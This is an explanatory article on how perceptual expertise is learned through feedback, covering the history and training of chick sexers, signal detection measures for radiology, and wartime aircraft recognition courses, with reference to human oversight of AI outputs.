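# Perceptual expertise trained by feedback: chick sexing, radiology and the detection of flawed AI outputs

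## What is perceptual expertise and how is it measured?

Perceptual expertise is the ability, gained through extensive practice, to classify things of a particular kind quickly and accurately by sight, sound or touch. *Defining a Link between Perceptual Learning and Attention* (Yotsumoto and Watanabe, 2008) gives the examples of jewellers, who grade diamonds that look identical to everyone else, and airport security officers, who find a forbidden object in the X-ray of a suitcase within seconds. Radiologists and the hatchery workers who sort day-old chicks by sex are the other usual examples. Much of the skill seems to come from judging many cases and learning each time whether the judgement was right, and many experts have trouble saying what they look for.

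People concerned with checking AI systems have recently become interested in these skills. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but overseers (the people who accept, reject or escalate what a system produces) often miss its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. Participants missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Training their perception might improve it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend training and feedback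 on past outcomes as possible supports for overseers, but do not base this on a training experiment.

### Perceptual learning and its mechanisms

Perceptual expertise comes from perceptual learning, a lasting improvement, through practice, in telling things apart by sight, sound or touch. The definition derives from one the psychologist Eleanor Gibson gave in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) explains what each part of it rules out. If someone stares at a waterfall and then sees the rocks beside it move, that doesn't count, because the effect wears off in seconds. The effects of laser eye surgery last, but they don't come from practice. A concert-goer who finds out that a movement is a scherzo may have gained only a belief, with no change in what they hear. Some philosophers accept better performance as enough for a change in perception, while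 others hold that the thing must also come to look or sound different to the person. Training experiments measure performance, which is also what matters in a hospital or a hatchery.

How does the improvement come about? Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, sorted the evidence by mechanism, and the Encyclopedia follows this classification.

One mechanism is a shift of attention towards informative features. Expert fencers watch an opponent's upper trunk, while less experienced fencers watch the upper legs. This habit is not fully under the fencer's control. In a classic experiment that Goldstone cites, people practised searching for certain letters, and those letters still drew their attention when they later had to ignore them. Attention can also settle on the wrong thing, as when a badly coached golfer watches the putter.

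Another mechanism is differentiation, in which people learn to distinguish things that used to seem the same. Parents of identical twins, for example, learn to tell them apart. Adult Japanese speakers can learn to hear the difference between English /r/ and /l/, but the training apparently had to use natural words, many different speakers and immediate feedback for the learning to carry over to new words and voices.

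In unitization, the learner comes to perceive a group of features as a single thing, as a practised reader takes in a written word without going through its letters. Turning the object upside down is a good test for unitization because it breaks up the familiar whole. Inversion badly impairs face recognition, and it also impairs recognition of dog breeds, but only in dog experts. Unitization is compatible with differentiation, though it looks like the reverse, because practice tends to separate parts that vary independently and to fuse parts that always occur together.

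Goldstone adds a fourth mechanism, imprinting, in which the perceptual system stores particular examples or builds detectors for them. One drawback is that doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease.

The learning is also often narrow. People who practise judging whether one line sits slightly above another often show no improvement when they must judge whether it sits to the left or right, or when the lines fall on a different part of the retina. More varied training examples slow learning but improve performance on new examples. A score on the practice examples can therefore badly overstate what someone has learned, so a serious test needs examples the learner has never seen.

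### Four ways to teach a distinction

"Learning from examples" can mean several different things, and a good deal of confusion about chick sexers and radiologists comes from not saying which.

In exposure without labels, the learner is given many examples but isn't told what they are. This is sometimes enough. In a 1955 experiment, people got better at telling similar scribbles apart without feedback. But in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, a control group that judged spiral patterns over repeated sessions without feedback did not improve significantly, and people trained with feedback finished well ahead of them. *Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning* suggests a way to reconcile such results. Learning without feedback appears to occur when some trials are easy enough for success to be obvious, so learners more or less supply their own feedback.

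Labelled examples show the learner the answer from the start. *With or without Feedback?* compared this method with feedback training in children with a language disorder. In the labelled version, a picture appeared above two options, one already outlined in green, and the child pressed the matching button. In the feedback version, the child guessed first and then saw ticks or crosses. Because there were only two options, both methods gave the child the same information about the picture, but a child who guessed also learned whether their own judgement was right.

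In training by feedback alone, the learner guesses first and is then told the right answer, but never which features to use. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) call this global feedback in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*. Their trainees, who had no medical background, were told each breast X-ray's category after viewing it, but not where the abnormality was or what it looked like.

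Cue instruction tells or shows the learner which feature to look at and what it indicates, which feedback alone does not do. A single page of such instruction brought students close to expert chick sexers on a set of photographs. Goldstone also describes a beer-tasting experiment in which more familiarity with the vocabulary of beer flavours did not improve people's ability to tell beers apart. Words seem to help when they direct attention to something the learner can already see. Goldstone leaves open whether reading a page of instructions can change perception itself.

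According to *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, radiology residents typically learn to read plain X-rays by rules, usually without large batches of similar cases or immediate feedback based on a reliable answer key.

Feedback is only as good as the answers it is based on. An outcome label is the established true answer for an example, such as a biopsy result or the sex of a chick on dissection. A trainee who learns from a senior colleague's opinions instead will pick up the colleague's errors along with the skill. Outcome labels can also contain information that no expert sees in the example. A mammogram with no visible tumour can be labelled "abnormal" because the woman developed cancer some years later. Only feedback training needs a label for every example. Exposure needs none, and cue instruction needs labels only beforehand, to establish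 that the cue works.

The literature readily confuses the claim that experts cannot say how they make their judgements with the claim that nobody told them how. An expert's inability to explain a method is poor evidence about how the expert was trained. Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's, using many cues that are each unreliable, and would struggle to list them, but this doesn't show how they learned to do it. A radiologist might have learned a sign from a textbook and, twenty years later, see that a film is abnormal before any rule comes to mind. A trainee who gets only right-or-wrong feedback, on the other hand, may work out a good rule and be able to state it. Raat and colleagues call learning of this kind implicit because the learner received no instruction about features, and they do not assume that it is unconscious.

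### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a reader judges 200 X-rays, half of them abnormal. Calling an abnormal film abnormal is a hit, and calling it normal is a miss. Calling a normal film abnormal is a false alarm, and calling it normal is a correct rejection. The hit rate alone doesn't show how well a reader can tell abnormal films from normal ones, since a reader who calls every film abnormal has a hit rate of 100%.

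Signal detection theory combines the hit rate with the false-alarm rate. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence on a single scale, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains for airport screeners. Abnormal films give more evidence of abnormality on average, but the process is noisy, so the bell curves for abnormal and normal films overlap and no reader can separate the two perfectly. The reader says "abnormal" whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen point on the scale, called the criterion. The reader's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means the reader performs at chance.

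Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to compute these quantities from data. In the simplest case:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A reader with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. The criterion, c, is 0, meaning that the reader favours neither answer. If the same reader becomes more cautious and demands half a standard deviation more evidence before saying "abnormal", hits fall to about 63% and false alarms to 9%. The share of correct answers drops from 80% to 77%, but d′ is still 1.68 because only the criterion has changed, not the reader's ability to tell abnormal from normal. This is the main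 reason for using d′ in training studies, where a course that merely makes people more suspicious will raise their hit rate without improving that ability.

Accuracy can also be calculated from d′. If an observer has a d′ of 1 and no bias, the criterion lies half a standard deviation from each peak. About 69% of each bell curve falls on the correct side of the criterion, so the observer catches 69% of abnormal films, raises false alarms on 31% of normal ones, and is right about 69% of the time.

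The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, and researchers have to adjust the data. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery, added half a count to the affected cell. A high d′ from a short test with almost no errors is a rough estimate.

If observers rate how suspicious each case looks instead of answering yes or no, their performance can be measured by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random abnormal case gets a more suspicious rating than a random normal one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the measure does not depend on how suspicious a case must look before an observer calls it abnormal. If the curves for normal and abnormal cases are equally wide, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 1.68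 to 0.88.

Research on AI oversight already uses AUC. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, showed 12 people with teaching experience the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, and asked how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale to make them wrong. The raters' agreement ratings distinguished 26 of these planted errors from 80 sound scores with an AUC of 0.77, roughly the level of the d′ = 1 observer. Planting errors is an easy way to obtain outcome labels, since the researchers know what they altered. But they excluded planted errors that a viewer could not verify from the video, so 0.77 probably overstates how well the raters would detect subtler mistakes.

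### Why prevalence matters

The probability that a particular alarm is correct depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are abnormal, so d′ and AUC alone do not give it. At a screening clinic, suppose 5 of 1,000 women have cancer and the unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 examines them all. The observer catches 69% of the 5 cancers, or about 3.5, and raises false alarms for 31% of the other 995 women, or about 307. About 3.5 of some 310 alarms are therefore correct, or 1.1%.

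A woman whose film the observer flags is more than twice as likely to have cancer as the average woman at the clinic. But the observer's verdict alone does not justify a biopsy, and a stricter criterion only partly helps, as the table's second row shows. For comparison, *Automated Breast Image Classification Using Features from Its Discrete Cosine Transform* reports a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6% for American screening programmes.

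| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | "Abnormal" verdicts that are correct, at 5 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| Very strict | 9% | 1% | 1.0 | 4.4% |
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 2.0% |
| US screening programmes | 84.1% | 9.6% | 2.3 | 4.2% |

Plain accuracy is misleading here, because someone who calls every film normal is right 99.5% of the time and finds no cancers. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that radiologists do better than chance after a momentary glimpse of a mammogram. When cancer is this rare, such an ability can be real but still unsafe to act on by itself.

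The same arithmetic applies to overseers. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores their raters saw. At that error rate, about 47% of an unbiased overseer's objections would be correct if the overseer had a d′ of 1. If the AI system made an error in one of every hundred outputs, about 2% of the same overseer's objections would be correct.

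## Do chick sexers really learn without being told what to look for?

Some of the earliest Western chick sexers learned with an illustrated textbook beside the bird, and a description of the visible difference was in print before the first North American schools opened. Yet chick sexers are the standard example of people who learned a difficult distinction from feedback alone. In the popular story, a trainee guesses a chick's sex, hears "yes" or "no" from a master, and after thousands of chicks can tell the sexes apart, though neither of them can say what the difference is. Trainees did learn on live birds that experts checked, and some sexers do report verdicts they can't explain.

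### A discovery from anatomy

Roosters' combs only appear about a month after hatching. Egg producers want to know a chick's sex much sooner, because males eat feed but never lay. People had kept poultry for thousands of years without finding a way to tell that early.

The method came from Kiyoshi Masui, a Japanese geneticist. According to the World's Poultry Science Association, Masui was studying the genital organs of domestic fowl when he found a tiny rudimentary copulatory organ in male chicks. It lies in the cloaca, the chamber just inside the bird's single rear opening, the vent. In 1925 he reported that people could sex day-old chicks by looking for this organ with the naked eye. Oregon State University dates the technique to 1924 and credits Masui and two colleagues at the Chiba experiment station. *Sorting sex, controlling sex*, a 2023 history of Masui's research, adds that he later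 used chick sexing in his own genetic experiments.

An anatomist found the cue first, and other people then learned to use it quickly. The skill did not begin with intuitive chick sexers whose method scientists later worked out.

Masui's method reached the World's Poultry Congress in 1927, and a Japanese delegate demonstrated it at a later congress in Rome. Orpington then told readers of *Poultry Keeping*, a New Zealand newspaper column, in 1933 that the male has a tiny white point, visible only under a strong electric light, and that the female has none. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), the best-known study of the skill, describes how it spread to the United States. In 1934 a Japanese delegation visiting the University of British Columbia demonstrated the method to hatchery representatives from Washington State, and schools for sexers opened that year in Washington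 and in Petaluma, California.

In Japan, the Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School ran two-year courses and had trained more than 1,400 sexers by 1934, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017). S. John Nitta, who had learned the craft in a Japanese hatchery, founded the American Chick Sexing Association in 1938. By 1950 about 90% of the sexers in the United States were Japanese Americans.

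### Opening the vent and reading the bead

Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson sex chicks that were only a few hours old. Carlson was a member of the first class at Petaluma and had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. A sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings, and uses both thumbs and a forefinger to turn the vent outwards. This exposes the genital eminence, a bump about the size of a pinhead that sexers call the bead. Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb.

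The work came in bursts, because chicks get harder to sex as they age. Roy Akune, a sexer who trained in Chicago, told Nikkei Chicago (2016) that he sometimes worked for 24 hours without sleep and ate while driving to the next hatchery.

A professional can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. That allows 3.6 seconds for each chick, with about a seventh of the time spent looking and most of the rest spent handling. Forsyth, who taught some of the first classes in Canada, wrote in *Learning to Sex Chicks* (1934) that beginners could not spend too long practising how to open the vent. If they turn it out too little, the bead stays hidden, and if they turn it out too far, the intestine slides out and covers everything. This is a problem for the popular story, because a trainee can't tell from "wrong" alone whether they misread the bead or never exposed it.

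### The sexer as a philosophical example

The cognitive scientist Richard Horsey reports that expert sexers, when asked how they do it, say that "in many cases they have no idea how they make their decisions". Pacific Standard repeated the remark and described Japanese students as intuiting the signs of a chick's sex instead of consciously identifying them.

Philosophers took up the example because such a sexer seems to have knowledge without reasons. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) cites Robert Brandom's 1998 paper on the insights and blind spots of reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. A sexer might correctly say that a chick is male, and be right about 98 chicks in 100, but be unable to point to anything about the chick that supports the verdict. A reliabilist can say that this sexer knows the chick is male. Anyone who thinks that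 knowledge requires reasons must either deny this or show that the sexer has a reason.

Working sexers had a good reason to believe their verdicts. Hatcheries carefully counted their errors and paid them accordingly, so a professional could say "I'm right 99 times in 100", though that reason doesn't describe anything about the chick. A trainee who has become reliable but hasn't yet heard their score would be a purer example of someone who judges correctly without being able to give a reason.

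Philosophers often use the example of a chick sexer who can't give reasons for their judgments. The example works no matter how the sexer learned, so its popularity isn't evidence about how people learn to sex chicks.

Some sexers can state the cue they use. Youngsim Jung Dixon, who sexed chicks for the breeding company Cobb Europe, explained it to a reporter using a soft toy and a plastic model. According to Quine's *British chicken sexing in crisis*, she said that males look more three-dimensional and females look flat, and that the two are very similar in about 10% of chicks.

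### A minute of instruction

Irving Biederman first came across the problem in a textbook by Eleanor Gibson, which reproduced 18 pictures of chicks' vents, nine male and nine female, that T. H. Canfield had published in 1941. Biederman studied the pictures on and off for almost two decades and could not find the difference between the sexes. Other psychologists had tried, and all but one admitted they had failed.

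Biederman and Shiffrar found Carlson through a 1984 newspaper profile and asked him to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw a simple contrast: the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch, and some sexers had already been saying something similar, calling males "round" and females "pointy". Biederman and Shiffrar thought the contrast made a good cue because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint.

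They then tested whether novices could use it. Thirty-six students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing sorted the 18 pictures into males and females. The researchers told them that half were male but gave no feedback. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet with instructions to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between the ends of the lobes or just above them. A male's swelling would be round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. A female's would be pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish. The sheet showed two examples of each sex. All 36 participants then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professional sexers, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, also sorted them.

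| Group | First sorting | Second sorting | Approximate d′, if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% | 0.5, then 2.0 |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% | 0.5, then 0.2 |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – | 1.2 |

After a minute's reading, the novices did better than people who had spent decades in the job. They also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got each picture right, then correlated those shares between the groups. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before the novices read the instruction sheet and .82 after. Novices who had not read the sheet answered much the same way both times, with a correlation of .87 between their two attempts.

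The professionals were at a disadvantage because Canfield had made the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types. The two most common types of each sex made up roughly 60% of the 10,000 commercial chicks he surveyed but only 4 of the 18 pictures, and the professionals never got those four wrong. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs, the professionals rose to 84.1%, still below the instructed novices at 89.8%. Novices without instruction scored 65.3%.

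Even the weighted figure is far below the 98% or more that professionals achieve at work. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the gap came from using pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and relax the vent and watch the bead change shape. Photographs can also mislead, and all five professionals called one female a male because the camera angle made her concave bead look convex.

Another problem is that the novices sorted the same 18 pictures the rule came from. The researchers had worked out the rule from Carlson's markings on those pictures and the known sex of each chick. Nobody tested the novices on new pictures or live birds, so 84% may overstate how well the rule works in general. Biederman and Shiffrar themselves thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals in a hatchery, where the work also demands manual skill.

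I put less weight on two other weaknesses. The instructed novices all came from one university and the uninstructed ones from another, but the groups started within two points of each other and finished 30 points apart. The correlation of .82 is striking partly because averaging over many novices gives a steadier result than averaging over a few experts. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the five professionals at random, the two halves correlated at only .57.

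The central result still holds: a cue that people can put into words separates most male chicks from most females, and a novice can start using it within a minute. But the experiment can't show that feedback would have failed, because Biederman and Shiffrar did not train any group by feedback alone. The novices who didn't improve had received neither instruction nor feedback, so their results show only that a second look at unlabelled pictures doesn't help. We don't know whether they would have found the bulge themselves if someone had told them "right" or "wrong" after each picture, or how many pictures they would have needed.

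### Months for the common chicks, years for the rare ones

In interviews, the five professionals estimated that they had taken an average of 2.4 months (range 1.5 to 3.5) to reach 95% accuracy. At their best they reached 99.4% at 960 birds an hour, which took two to six years of practice at about a million birds a year. Some said they spent most of this time learning the different "types", the many forms that the bead and the folds around it can take. One sexer put the number of types at 45 for each sex, while another had heard there were over 1,000.

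Chick sexers spend years on the last few percent of accuracy because their pay depends on it. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for every chick a sexer got right and charged 35 cents for every error, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. Someone with 95% accuracy would lose 80 cents on every 100 chicks, while someone with 99.4% would earn 78 cents.

Trainees sexed live birds, which an expert then checked. The interviews support this part of the popular story best. None of the five interviewees remembered seeing a simple diagram like the ones on the instruction sheet or any pictures of chicks' vents, though one had attended a school for sexers.

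The feedback was good but not perfect. An expert who is right 99% of the time gives a trainee almost as reliable an answer as dissection would. When experienced sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs, so they learned the true sex of the birds that were hardest to judge. But a sexer could also "bury" a possible mistake by calling any doubtful chick male. Hatcheries had no use for the males, so presumably few people ever discovered a female among them, whereas a male among the hens would eventually grow a comb. A sexer who relied on customer complaints would therefore have heard only about males mistaken for females.

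The sexers had also learned not to let the running count influence them. If a tray seemed to contain far too many males, they resisted calling the remaining difficult chicks female. When they doubted their work, they sorted the whole batch again and almost never changed a decision.

These are the memories of five people, four of them retired, and memory is a poor guide to what a teacher said decades earlier. They told Biederman and Shiffrar that they were looking for the bead, which suggests that they had some instruction. Knowing that there is a bead, and that its appearance reveals the chick's sex, is the most important half of what the instruction sheet teaches.

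### What the first Western students read

Horsey, by contrast, describes teachers showing students rare or confusing examples, discussing them, and explicitly pointing out the cues. He and the five sexers could both be right, since schools and hatcheries may have taught differently, but documents from the 1930s show that explicit teaching existed from the beginning.

Beeson (1934) wrote *Chick Sexing* for a Canadian poultry magazine while teaching himself the method with an illustrated textbook, *Sexing Baby Chicks*. He warned that nobody could learn from the book alone, but thought it just as unreasonable to try without it. Students had to compare its photographs with live chicks and learn six types of male and four of female. Two young men from British Columbia, who had reached between 80% and 90% accuracy within months, told Beeson that without the book a student would find it extremely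 difficult to classify what they saw. His article suggests that pictures of the variations in chicks' vents were in circulation several years before Canfield's, which Biederman and Shiffrar believed were the only ones.

Beeson was also answering letters from readers who had heard that the method worked only for Japanese people with some extra sense. He dismissed this as a Western fantasy about "the Oriental" and insisted that ordinary people could learn to sex chicks. The idea of a mysterious gift is therefore as old in the West as chick sexing itself, and it drew on racial stereotypes before psychologists or philosophers took an interest. The idea has persisted. John Vincent, a manager at Cobb Europe, told Quine that he didn't know whether his sexers' ability was "God-given or trained".

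After two weeks of very occasional practice, Beeson could sex chicks with about 80% accuracy, and he said that this level was easy because about 80 chicks in 100 are of easy types. He also reported that about 40% of females still have a visible bump at hatching, which suggests why 80% is easy to reach. If all males have a bump, a beginner who calls every chick with a bump male will get every male and 60% of the females right, or 80% overall. To do better, a student has to use the shape of the bead and the list of types to tell male bumps from female ones.

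Forsyth's first class learned even faster. He taught about 15 hatcherymen for four days, after which six of them were 90% to 95% accurate and the rest at least 80%. He was setting up more schools at the time, so he had good reason to be enthusiastic, and he gives no details of the test. His students knew from the start that the bump inside the vent shows the chick's sex, and he taught them step by step how to expose it. *Canadian Poultry Magazine*, in a look back at the period, says his articles on the method ran from July to October 1934.

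Other estimates of the training time are much longer. Shimada, in lecture notes from Nagoya University, gives six months of schooling in Japan and then two to five years of practice, with an examination that requires 98% accuracy at 1,200 chicks an hour. The estimates differ partly because they refer to different levels of skill. Students seem to have reached 80% accuracy at an unhurried pace within days or weeks of learning the cue, but reaching 98% at full speed took years of practice and correction. An old Utah newspaper article, *Sexing of Baby Chicks Proves Difficult Task*, says a student needs expert instruction, practice on thousands of chickens, and the investigation of errors.

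Words alone would not have been enough for these students, because written descriptions of the sexes conflict. Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet describes males as round and females as pointed or flat, but *Automated chick gender determination using optical coherence tomography and deep learning*, a study of machine sexing, describes the male structure as cone-shaped and the female one as a smaller hemisphere. Without a photograph to compare with the chick, a student might misunderstand the description and learn the rule backwards.

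### "There was nothing there"

Experts say they don't know how they decide, even if students learn a cue they can put into words. Horsey explains this by arguing that almost nobody knows how they recognise anything. People identify chairs, tigers and friends quickly and accurately, but can't say which features they relied on. Chick sexers are in the same position, but their skill is very hard to acquire while the others come without effort, and that difference needs explaining.

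He argues that recognition depends on individual cues even when it feels like a single impression. His main evidence comes from research on reading. In experiments by Guy Van Orden, people who had to say whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing, although practised readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance.

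Horsey then suggests how people learn such cues. People can learn unconsciously which features go with which category, but experiments on implicit learning suggest that they do so only for features they are attending to. They attend to the useful features of faces and animals without being told to, but not to those of a chick's vent, which would explain how poultry keepers could handle chicks for thousands of years and learn nothing about their sex. On this view, a teacher or a book directs the student's attention to the bead, and the student then learns unconsciously from feedback which of its features go with which sex. Horsey extends the argument to bird-watchers and aircraft spotters.

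The account fits the history well and explains why Biederman failed for two decades until Carlson showed him where to look. But Horsey didn't test it on chick sexers. He argued by analogy from reading and laboratory tasks. The history would also fit a simpler explanation, that students apply the rule consciously at first and stop noticing that they are doing so after a few hundred thousand chicks.

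The hardest reports to explain are those in which the cue seems to be missing. R. D. Martin, who trained sexers and wrote *The Specialist Chick Sexer* (1994), recalled a colleague saying of one bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Martin attributed this to intuition, and thought intuition must play a part in many decisions when sexers sort 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour.

The colleague may have been using other cues. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that when the bead is uninformative, experts rely on their memory of particular types and the contours that go with each. Touch may also contribute, since Spasowska, Ahsan and Batkowska (2026), in *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, describe sexers as judging the eminence by sight or by feel. If either explanation is right, the popular story comes closest to the truth for these birds, because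 no book could describe hundreds of rare forms and sexers would have had to learn them from long practice with correction. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that an album of rare types could shorten those years considerably, but they didn't test the idea.

The colleague may also have been wrong. The anecdote includes no mention of a dissection, and by the ordinary rule a chick with no visible bead is female. Sexers who are right 99% of the time are entitled to some confidence, but their errors will be concentrated among birds like this one. To find out, someone would have to collect the chicks for which sexers report seeing nothing, record the sexers' verdicts, and dissect every chick.

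### How far machines have taken over

Most of the world's hatcheries for laying hens still rely on human sexers. In *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined*, Rosado (2026) describes sorting by hand after visual inspection as standard worldwide. Spasowska and colleagues call vent sexing the main technique in the major markets.

The most serious competition comes from sexing in the egg, which lets hatcheries remove male embryos instead of killing billions of male chicks each year. Some machines detect the colour of the embryo's feathers through the shell, which works only in breeds whose sexes differ in colour. Others examine the embryo's gonads using magnetic resonance imaging and AI, or test a little fluid drawn from the egg. As of June 2026, these machines had sexed about 40% of the European Union's commercial laying hens, up from 34% in April 2025, according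 to Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026). The share was about 52% in Norway and at least 85% in Switzerland, but under 1% in the United States. Germany and France have banned the killing of male chicks, and Italy's ban takes effect in January 2027.

In-egg sexing still supplies only something like 1% or 2% of the world's new hens. European machines produce about 100 million female chicks a year, while Rosado's figures imply that the egg industry slaughters and has to replace some 7 billion hens annually. Manual sexing is also hard for the new machines to beat, since Innovate Animal Ag puts its accuracy at about 98.5%.

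Breeders have also reduced the need for the skill by producing chicks whose sex is easy to see. In some lines the females' wing feathers grow faster than the males', and in others the down differs in colour. Workers need little training to sort these chicks. They can sort 2,000 to 2,500 an hour by their feathers, though with only 80% to 95% accuracy, according to *Facial Chick Sexing* (Veganzones Rodriguez, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Companies are also automating the sorting of hatched chicks. In June 2026 Merck Animal Health agreed to buy Targan, which makes a sexing machine called WingScan (The Poultry Site, *Targan announces sale to Merck Animal Health*, 2026). In The Poultry Site's *Case Study* of the machine, one hatchery customer predicts that nobody will be sexing chicks by hand in a few years. Veganzones Rodriguez and colleagues trained a system to sex chicks from photographs of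 their faces, which human sexers don't look at, and it was right 82% of the time.

The same paper describes a commercial machine from Xiashu Technology that splits the job between a person and an AI system. The operator opens the vent and holds it up to a camera, and the system, which was trained on millions of images, determines the chick's sex from the bead. Together they sort 1,000 chicks an hour with 98.5% accuracy, about as well as a professional. The operator needs five days of training, compared with about 18 months for a human sexer. If those figures are right, opening the vent, which worried Forsyth's students, is the easier half of the job, and most of a sexer's training goes into learning to tell males from females by sight.

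## How were aircraft spotters and birdwatchers taught to recognise things at a glance?

Britain began teaching people to recognise aircraft in 1940, when an invasion by air seemed imminent and soldiers and civilian spotters had to tell friendly planes from hostile ones. Some aircraft enthusiasts could already do this very well. Horsey, drawing on a 1958 paper by the British psychologist Mary Allan, reports that there were too few of them, and that they didn't know how they had acquired the skill or how to pass it on. The new training centres had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

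In chick sexing, by contrast, an anatomist found the cue before anyone had the skill. Aircraft are also easier for beginners, because people pick up some ability to tell them apart just from seeing them. The difficulty is the number of types. An American cadet in the Second World War had to learn roughly 40, many of them very similar, and each looks quite different from the front, the side and below.

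### Checklists and flashes

In the earliest courses, students looked at pictures and silhouettes and tried to memorise each plane's features in a fixed order: wings, engines, fuselage, tail (Gibson, 1947, *Motion Picture Testing and Research*). The initials gave the method its name, WEFT. Students first had to learn its vocabulary. The wartime training text *Aircraft Recognition* defines terms such as "dihedral", for wings that slope upwards from the body, before it introduces 30 British, Allied and German types.

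The psychologist James Gibson led a US Army Air Forces unit that tested training methods. He thought WEFT put too much emphasis on features that had names. Students often memorised features that didn't distinguish a plane from similar ones, and they got little practice identifying planes.

In 1942 Samuel Renshaw of Ohio State University opened a school that taught a very different method. He projected planes onto a screen for shorter and shorter times, down to a seventy-fifth or even a hundredth of a second. He believed that such a brief flash forces people to take in the whole shape instead of adding up its parts, and that a trained observer sees more accurately in a short exposure than in a long one. His students also read strings of digits flashed on the screen, which supposedly widened their field of vision. Almost anyone could learn to name planes at these speeds, and the demonstrations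 impressed officials. The US Navy adopted the method in 1942 and the Army Air Forces in 1943. Some specialists admired it as progressive teaching, while others thought it was close to a cult.

In the flash courses, Renshaw's followers also gave students feedback, which attracted much less attention than the flashes. After each flash, the students wrote down the plane's name. The instructor then usually confirmed or corrected their answers at once and showed the slide again for longer. WEFT students mostly studied labelled examples and lists of features. Even if the flash courses worked better, the advantage might have come entirely from the feedback.

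### The wartime trials

Gibson's unit tested these ingredients separately on aviation trainees at Santa Ana in California.

To test whether brief flashes improved training, three groups of about 160 students took the same 30-hour course with the same slides and amount of drill. One group saw each slide for a full second, another for about a tenth of a second, and the third worked up gradually to a fiftieth of a second. The groups did equally well on a test that used motion pictures. On a test with slides, all three did best when they had a whole second to look. The fiftieth-of-a-second group beat the one-second group only on slides shown for a fiftieth of a second, which the one-second group had never practised.

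The flash courses trained gunners to name a plane in a fiftieth of a second, a skill that was also of little use in combat. Gunners needed to be accurate at long range, because aircraft usually appeared far away and a gunner who recognised one while it was still more than 1,000 yards off had time to prepare. Once a fighter pointed its nose at them, they fired at it whatever it looked like.

The trial comparing whole shapes with features had a closer result. Instructors told three classes to learn each plane's overall form and never mentioned its parts, while three other classes learned an agreed list of distinctive features. Both groups practised on the same slides. On the final slide test, the classes that had learned features averaged 41.2 planes out of 45, and the others 40.0. Chance would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 100 trials, but the gap on the motion-picture test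 was not significant. Gibson called the advantage slight, but Vicory's *A Brief History of Aircraft Identification Training* (1968) made it sound more decisive. The trial may have understated the value of features, since the whole-shape students could read about them in manuals after class.

Those students also kept asking how to tell a plane from the one most like it, such as the C-46 from the C-47. Seeing the two side by side on the screen did not satisfy them, because they wanted the instructor to put the difference into words.

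The clearest result came from a trial that tested the effect of correction. About 280 trainees learned the names of 20 obscure foreign planes from 20 slides. Half of them saw each slide three times while an instructor announced the plane's name. The other half did the same on the first showing, but on the next two they had to write down each name before they heard it, then mark or correct their answer. Both groups looked at the slides for the same total time. When everyone had to name the planes on a fourth showing, the trainees who had guessed and checked did much better, by a margin far too large to be chance.

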